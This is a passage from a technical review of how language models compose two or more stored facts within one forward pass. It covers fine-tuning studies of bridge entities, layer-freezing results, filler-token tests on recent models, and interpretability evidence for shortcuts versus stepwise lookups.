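Balesni and colleagues had tried to move the bridge towards the name as an output in one version and towards its input embedding in the other. Neither target works here, even when training moves the bridge towards it. Their hypothesis that the bridge has an unsuitable form was therefore right, but "input" has to mean the representation the model builds in its intermediate layers, not the embedding that enters the first layer.

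This also explains an apparent conflict with results from looped transformers, where mixing in the input embedding repaired composition almost completely. A looped model starts its second pass at the bottom layer, which normally receives embeddings, whereas a standard transformer starts the second lookup higher up, where the model has already processed the name through several layers.

The second row further complicates the contrast between outputs and inputs. When the model is about to copy a name, its state predicts that name almost perfectly and also works as a bridge. One representation can therefore serve both roles, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce one that does.

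The link between the form of the bridge and two-hop accuracy isn't peculiar to Shi's loss function, because it also appears with AlphaEdit, an existing method that changes a fact in the early layers and has no loss term for the bridge. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit's bridges were closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68% of cases across the reading window, and the edited model answered 53% of the two-hop questions correctly. A weak version of LEGIBLE moved the bridge about as far and scored 51%.

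### New facts in second place

In Shi's 213 questions, the new fact always comes first. Ordinary fine-tuning alone gave 81–89% accuracy when the new fact came last, but this is weak evidence that new facts work well as second hops. Each copy of the model had just learned only a few facts, and the answer was a name it had practised producing, so it could have given that name without looking anything up. The errors on the 213 questions show how easily this happens, since in 25–56% of them the fine-tuned models answered with the newly taught bridge.

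Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) ran a better test of both positions in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open language model, on 20 facts about invented people and real cities. In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop. After learning which city John Doe lives in, the model had to name the language spoken there. In the other dataset, the new fact was the second hop. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji Temple.

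They ranked the right answer against the other answers in the dataset by the probability the model gave each one. A rank of 0 is best, and random guessing would average about 9.5. Because all 20 facts were new, the model couldn't do well just by favouring a name it had recently learned. They also repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact first | New fact second |
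|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled every fact, but how it could use a fact depended on where the fact was stored. Facts in the earlier layers worked as the first hop, and facts in the last eight layers worked as the second. With no layers frozen, the model stored facts in both places, so it could use them for either hop.

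This supports part of the account from small transformers, since the two hops do depend on different layers, but it contradicts another part. In the random-graph experiments, training on a single fact didn't leave a copy that the upper layers could use as a second hop. OLMo acquired such a copy after about 20 update steps, without seeing the new fact in any chain.

The evidence for second hops is weaker than for first hops. A mean rank of 1.80 means that, on average, nearly two wrong names ranked above the right one. Feng and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B. All three could use new facts as first hops at some learning rates. They did worse when the new facts were second hops, but still better than before training.

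OLMo's ability to compose facts depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.000003, it learned the facts and could compose them. At 0.00001, it learned them just as well but composed them much worse. This complicates the comparison between Balesni and colleagues' two experiments, which differed in more than whether the second fact was invented. They used a rate of 0.00001 and one pass through the data when both facts were invented, but a rate of 0.00000075 and 20 passes when one was real. Suitable rates differ between models, so OLMo's results don't show that the higher rate caused the failure to compose two invented facts.

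### Facts first, then their consequences

Feng and colleagues also suggest that a language model acquires a second lookup that works on new facts when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If the model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, an error in predicting his language can train a lookup from Tokyo to Japanese. Otherwise, the model can only memorise his language.

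To test this, the researchers paired each of 20 cities with an animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. No sentence directly linked a city to its animal. OLMo learned both kinds of sentence for 80 people. It then learned only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people, and they tested whether it could infer the new people's animals.

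The model did well if the original training had presented the "dax" facts first or mixed the two kinds of sentence. It did much worse if all the "wug" sentences had come first, although it had learned every training sentence in each case. This is direct evidence from a language model that the timing of the two hops matters. When the first fact was not yet available, the model learned little about the second lookup that it could reuse, as the interdependence argument predicts.

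The effect was weaker in the other three models, and in some settings the order made little difference. Even OLMo kept some ability to infer the animals with the unfavourable order, and Feng and colleagues can't explain why.

They then isolated the weight changes from the second stage of facts-first training and added them to a copy of OLMo that had learned different person–city pairs. On inferences from these different pairs, the mean rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from training on the "wug" sentences alone gave a mean rank of 8.38. The second stage had therefore produced a lookup from cities to animals that also worked for other people. It had also produced some memorisation, because the animals from the original pairs moved up the ranking, from 8.55 to 3.30.

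### The same combinations in models trained from scratch

Results from fine-tuned models and small transformers trained from scratch agree in only some cases. In this table, a practised fact is one the model has used in that position in a chain, and a new fact is one it has learned only in isolation.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer trained from scratch | Fine-tuned language model |
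|---|---|---|---|
| New | Practised | Works after long training | Works, to very different degrees |
| Practised | New | Fails | Works in OLMo, less well in three others |
| New | New | Fails | Fails when the bridge is also invented |

The agreement in the first row is an inference. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and Ye and colleagues controlled which facts their models had practised as second hops. Text about people's countries has presumably given pretrained models practice in looking up a country's capital as a second hop, but none of the fine-tuning experiments checked the pretraining data. Zhang and Chen's caution about models trained only on answers also applies here.

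The small transformer needed millions of steps before new facts worked reliably as first hops, whereas OLMo needed about 20. A likely reason is that the small transformer had to learn a common representation of each bridge, while OLMo already had one for Tokyo.

The parallel doesn't hold for the second row. One possible explanation is that brief fine-tuning changes all the layers a little, so a fact is stored in several places, and training stops before weight decay can remove the copies that aren't needed for single-fact recall. Another is that OLMo's late layers already retrieve many facts about cities and can store one more in the same form. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but the result shows that a standard transformer can perform an unpractised second hop.

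### Missing circuit or unusable input?

When a new first fact is followed by a known second fact, the evidence suggests that the circuit for the second lookup works but receives the wrong input. Shi restored most of the lost accuracy by changing one hidden state, without further training, which couldn't have worked if the models had no second lookup. The curse here is a defect in how fine-tuning stores the first fact, so it isn't evidence that language models lack a general ability to compose facts.

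The original failure, with two invented facts, is harder to interpret. Shi applied LEGIBLE to cases where both facts were new, and it answered 85–89% of those questions correctly. But the bridges were real entities, and the answer was again a name the model had just practised producing. The example of Russ, Hay and Showing differs in both respects, since the models had no earlier knowledge of Hay as a person and had learned hundreds of possible birthplaces.

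Both problems could be present there. The state after "Russ's spouse" may not represent Hay in a usable form, and Hay's birthplace may not be available to the layers that would have to look it up. The staged training experiment is slight evidence against the second possibility, because it put the birthplaces in higher layers and the models still failed. However, the procedure also damaged recall of the facts, which weakens this evidence.

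Shi's replacement test could show whether the failure comes from the input to the second lookup or from the lookup itself. One would save the state at "Hay" from a middle layer while the model completes "Hay was born in", then insert it after "Russ's spouse" in the two-hop question. If the model answered "Showing", the second fact was available and the input caused the failure. If it still answered at chance whichever layer received the state, the model would lack the second lookup for that fact. Neither Shi nor Balesni and colleagues report this test on two invented facts.

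## Latent composition in pretrained language models

Well-known facts appear many times in pretraining data, in different wordings and often near other facts that follow from them. A language model therefore has far more opportunity to form a usable bridge between facts in pretraining than in fine-tuning on invented families, where Balesni and colleagues found only chance-level composition. Current models can chain facts from pretraining in one forward pass, and the newest can chain several. It is much harder to tell when in pretraining they acquire this ability.

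Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model misses despite knowing both single facts, did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew to 175 billion parameters. Larger models answered more two-hop questions, but they also knew more of the single facts, so the gap stayed about the same. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) examined the two hops separately in Meta's LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. It found substantial evidence for the first hop, which grew with model size, but only moderate evidence for the second, which did not grow. Scale therefore seemed to help models identify the bridge entity but not use it.

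Biran and colleagues proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that models can fail two-hop questions because the second lookup starts too late. In the models they studied, the bridge became readable at the end of the phrase describing it, and the second lookup started later, at the end of the question. By then the computation could already be past the layers that held the second fact. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it another chance to use those layers. They tried many pairs of layers for each question, and at least one pair produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly. Because they counted a success if any pair worked, this figure is an upper limit on what lateness explains.

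### What the newest models can chain

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is far better at latent composition than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a small test, both models were told to answer 24 questions immediately, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. In one of the longest chains, the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model has to start with Albert Einstein and find his birth city, the longest river there, the last national capital downstream, and the person that capital's airport is named after. Other versions of the question start further along the chain. The step counts in this table were calculated from the wording of the questions.

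| Where the question starts | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Most surnames have between four and eight letters, so a model that guessed among a handful of elements could be right about 20% of the time. Astra's score on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that it can do six steps. The rise from 20% to 100% is more convincing, because all four versions have the same answer and so are equally easy to guess. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how many similar questions it could answer.

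Astra's architecture may partly explain the improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a report by the news outlet The Information that Astra is a looped transformer. In small models, looping lets the model use the same stored facts at every hop, so a looped model should be good at long chains. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, not to recurrence. Astra and Sol probably also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't show whether looping contributed.

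A larger test of earlier models combines facts they have already learned in ways that probably no one has written down. Each chain starts from a number, such as the atomic number of technetium or the age at which Tupac Shakur died. The second hop uses that number to look up something else, such as the US state that joined the Union in that position or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might lead from the state to its motto or from the winner to their birthday.

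This design guards against memorised answers because the combinations are arbitrary, and against guessing because always giving the most common answer to a template would score under 5%. The same limit holds for guessing the intermediate steps. The test also avoids phrases like "17th US president", which are so common that a model can treat them almost as the person's name, with no real lookup.

The table shows results for two models, with and without filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. The filler here is the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

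| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model tested scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions. Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5.

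Filler adds positions where the same layers run in parallel. It can't carry a result from a high layer back to a low one, because the numbers are fixed in advance and the model writes no intermediate results. The large gains therefore suggest that these models often have enough layers for the chain of lookups but don't reliably complete every lookup at the positions they would normally use.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than those for Opus because Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test instead supplied the start of the model's reply and counted any response with returned reasoning as wrong. The scores could be too high if some reasoning went unreported, or too low because of the unusual format.

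### Facts in parallel and facts in sequence

A related pair of tests separates recalling two facts from chaining them. In the easier questions, the answer is a sum, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. A model can look up both numbers in the same layers and then add them, much as the small transformers did with comparisons. In the harder questions, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so the model must compute the sum before it can look up the element.

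| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Both models can presumably name an element easily when the question states its atomic number, so most of the drop seems to come from having to start that lookup in the middle of a forward pass. The comparison is imperfect because the harder set leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts.

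When the prompt repeated the problem and included a table of all possible answers for each hop, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop questions. So Opus 4.5 can carry a result from one step to the next several times in a single forward pass. Its difficulty seems to be retrieving stored facts at the right point, though matching text in a table is also simpler than recalling a fact.

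The improvement on multi-hop questions is part of a wider trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. Across 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, this time doubled about every 373 days and reached about three minutes. GPT-6 Astra's figure is probably between 8 minutes and an hour. This range is uncertain because Astra saturated many of the benchmarks and the estimate assumes that it would fail completely on ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks. Few of the benchmarks require chained recall, so the trend is better evidence about unwritten reasoning in general than about composition circuits.

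### Why countries work better than years

A test can exclude shortcuts by using arbitrary combinations. Yang and colleagues instead started from more natural questions and applied the deletion and document filters described earlier. The best models composed 80% of the remaining questions whose bridge was a country, but only 5% of those whose bridge was a year. An average over all the questions would depend mostly on how many of each type the test contained.

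Part of the difference arises before the second lookup. Yang and colleagues found hidden representations of the bridge more often in question types that models composed well. A model that can state Scarlett Johansson's birth year when asked may still not represent 1984 while processing "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". The finding is only a correlation across question types, so it doesn't show that a clearer representation of the year would be enough for the model to compose the two facts.

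There are several plausible reasons why a year makes a poor bridge, none of which anyone seems to have tested against the others:

- Many clues point to a person's country, including their name, their language and the places in their biography. Only the birth date itself gives the exact year.
- Neighbouring years probably have similar representations, so a slightly wrong bridge could retrieve facts about 1985 when the question needs 1984. Confusing two countries is less likely.
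- Many models split a year into more than one token. In small transformers, bridges with several tokens took longer to become usable.
- Text often uses a country as the middle of a chain, as in "the capital of her home country". It rarely goes from a person to a birth year and on to some unrelated event in that year.

The last of these is the exposure explanation from the experiments on facts seen only on their own. Many people lead to each birth year, just as many lead to each country, so the number of routes to the bridge can't explain the difference. But text continues to another fact more often from a country than from a birth year. If pretrained models need training on a fact as a second hop, they will have had much more of it for facts about countries.

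Removing shortcuts doesn't remove training examples that use the same fact as a second hop. Even if no document mentions a certain footballer together with Lisbon, the training text can still contain thousands of sentences that go from other people and things to Portugal and then to its capital. In the terms used for small transformers, the fact that Lisbon is Portugal's capital would be in-distribution. An accuracy of 80% on such questions shows that models can form new combinations, but not that they can use a fact as a second hop without having seen it used that way in training.

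Karmim and colleagues argue from their synthetic biographies that exposure to chains is necessary for latent composition. They leave open whether related facts appearing close together in long natural documents could replace explicit chains. They also point out that outsiders cannot diagnose proprietary models whose training data are secret. With an open corpus, researchers could count how often each fact appears as a second hop after some other first hop, and check whether that count predicts composition among facts that are equally common overall.

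Gemini 3 Pro's results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the exposure explanation. Nearly all the chains in that test go through a number, and in many the model has to add 1900 to get a year and then recall who won a prize that year. Text that leads from an atomic number to a Nobel laureate must be extremely rare. For a small transformer, practice with other routes to the same year would be enough. Some text provides that practice, but probably not much for every prize and year. The 60% score suggests that a large model can learn a second lookup that covers many facts of one kind, including facts it has rarely or never practiced as the second step. It also shows that the 5% for years was not a fixed limit.

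### Composition and shortcuts in the same pass

Accuracy on filtered questions can't show what a model does with ordinary questions, where shortcuts are available. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. The researchers make a graph by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute made of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then trace how much each feature contributed to the next token.

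For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a two-hop path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut in the same forward pass, since the graph connected "Dallas" directly to features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. A remembered link between Dallas and Austin can't produce Sacramento, so the later layers must have been using the state as a bridge. This intervention is the pretrained-model counterpart of moving a bridge into a different question. The evidence covers only a few examples, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter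 of the prompts they tried.

A document filter would exclude the Dallas question, even though the model does compose on it. A wrong answer on a question that passes the filter may mean only that the two-hop path is too weak to produce the right answer without help from a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues dispute that pretrained models generally resolve hops one at a time in successive layers. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J 6B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and labels for every intermediate entity. Their main evidence is that in four-hop questions, Llama's final answer is readable in a lower layer than the first intermediate entity, a pattern called layer-order inversion.

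In two-hop questions, the bridge becomes readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge first becomes readable at around layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the subject, and the answer at around layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For GPT-J, the averages are 4.4 and 8.4. The four-hop result is less general than its name suggests, because the inversion doesn't appear in GPT-J's averages, which are 5.4 for the first bridge and 9.5 for the final answer. However, only 42 four-hop questions were available for that model.

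To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues propose that the lower feed-forward layers recall many facts loosely related to the words of the question, including some that belong to later hops. Attention in the upper layers then selects the answer from these facts. On this account, an orderly circuit is only the most common pattern of recall, and a model can start to favor an answer before it has worked out the intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues found that early recall influenced the answer more in weaker models and on questions with more hops.

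One would also expect that pattern from shortcuts. For each model, the paper gives the number of questions for which the model recalled all the single facts, and how many of those it answered correctly. These counts are enough to calculate the compositionality gap.

| Model | Gap on two hops | Gap on three hops | Gap on four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

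Llama therefore answered 41% of the four-hop questions correctly when it knew every fact. In the test with arbitrary combinations, much stronger models were near chance on four hops. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that many of Llama's correct answers didn't come from four successive lookups. If the head entity is already associated with the answer, the answer can be readable early without any bridge entity. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

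The inversions are therefore good evidence that pretrained models often answer long natural questions without working through the steps in order. They are weak evidence against a composition circuit for two-hop questions, because there the order does match and the Dallas experiment shows the model using the bridge entity. Repeating the layer measurements on questions that pass Yang and colleagues' filters would show whether the inversions still occur without shortcuts.

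### Dating the ability within a pretraining run

Yang and colleagues report that latent multi-hop reasoning emerges during pretraining, so models don't need later training as assistants to acquire it. This finding doesn't establish which parts of the ability develop first. Comparing a language model with the small transformers would require tracking, for the same questions and at the same checkpoints, when the model could recall each fact, when the bridge became readable and consistent, and when the later layers began to use it. Nobody seems to have published such a record for a pretraining run on natural text.

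Comparing finished models can't show when latent two-hop reasoning forms during training. Gemini 3 Pro does more latent composition than GPT-4, but the two differ in size, data and training methods, any of which could explain the difference. A rise in ordinary two-hop accuracy isn't enough either, because a model that learned the shortcut from Dallas to Austin first and the path through Texas later would answer correctly throughout.

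It isn't obvious what a delay would mean in pretraining. In the random-graph experiments, memorisation happened at an identifiable point because the model trained repeatedly on the same data. A language model sees most passages about once, so each batch is mostly new to it, and its performance on the training data stays close to its performance on new text. It also never finishes memorising, because the training data keeps introducing new facts.

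Facts repeat even when passages don't. Thousands of documents may say in different words that Barack's wife is Michelle, so the natural unit for a delay is the individual question and not the training set. If t₁ and t₂ are the points in pretraining at which the model can reliably recall each single fact, and t₁₂ is the point at which it can reliably answer the two-hop question without a shortcut, then

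delay = t₁₂ − max(t₁, t₂).

For example, a model might reliably recall the marriage after 200 billion tokens of training, the birth year after 300 billion, and the answer to the two-hop question only after 900 billion. The delay would be 600 billion tokens. One could also measure the delay by counting how many times the two facts appeared in the text during that period, which would make common and rare facts easier to compare.

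The small experiments suggest conflicting answers about how long such delays should be in pretrained models. Ordinary text contains few two-hop statements per fact, and a low ratio of inferred to atomic facts lengthens the delay. But a particular two-hop statement seldom recurs often enough for the model to memorise its answer. This might shorten the delay, because the errors that could train a composition circuit would last longer than they do when a small transformer trains repeatedly on the same examples.

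Delays should also depend on when the model learns a fact. The first facts that lead to a type of bridge, such as a country, would have long delays while the circuit forms. Once the model has learned a general lookup from countries to capitals, it may be able to use a new fact about someone's country almost at once. Feng and colleagues saw something like this in OLMo, which could compose a new fact after about 20 update steps. A single average could hide this difference, so the questions would need sorting by bridge type and by when the model learned the facts.

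OLMo is a good candidate for this measurement because its developers have released intermediate checkpoints and the training text. However, a late rise in its accuracy might not come from a long-delayed circuit. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and some switch to more carefully selected text at the same time. Either change could improve two-hop answers. Patching the bridge at each checkpoint, as in the Dallas experiment, would help to distinguish a circuit that has just formed from one that has become more reliable.
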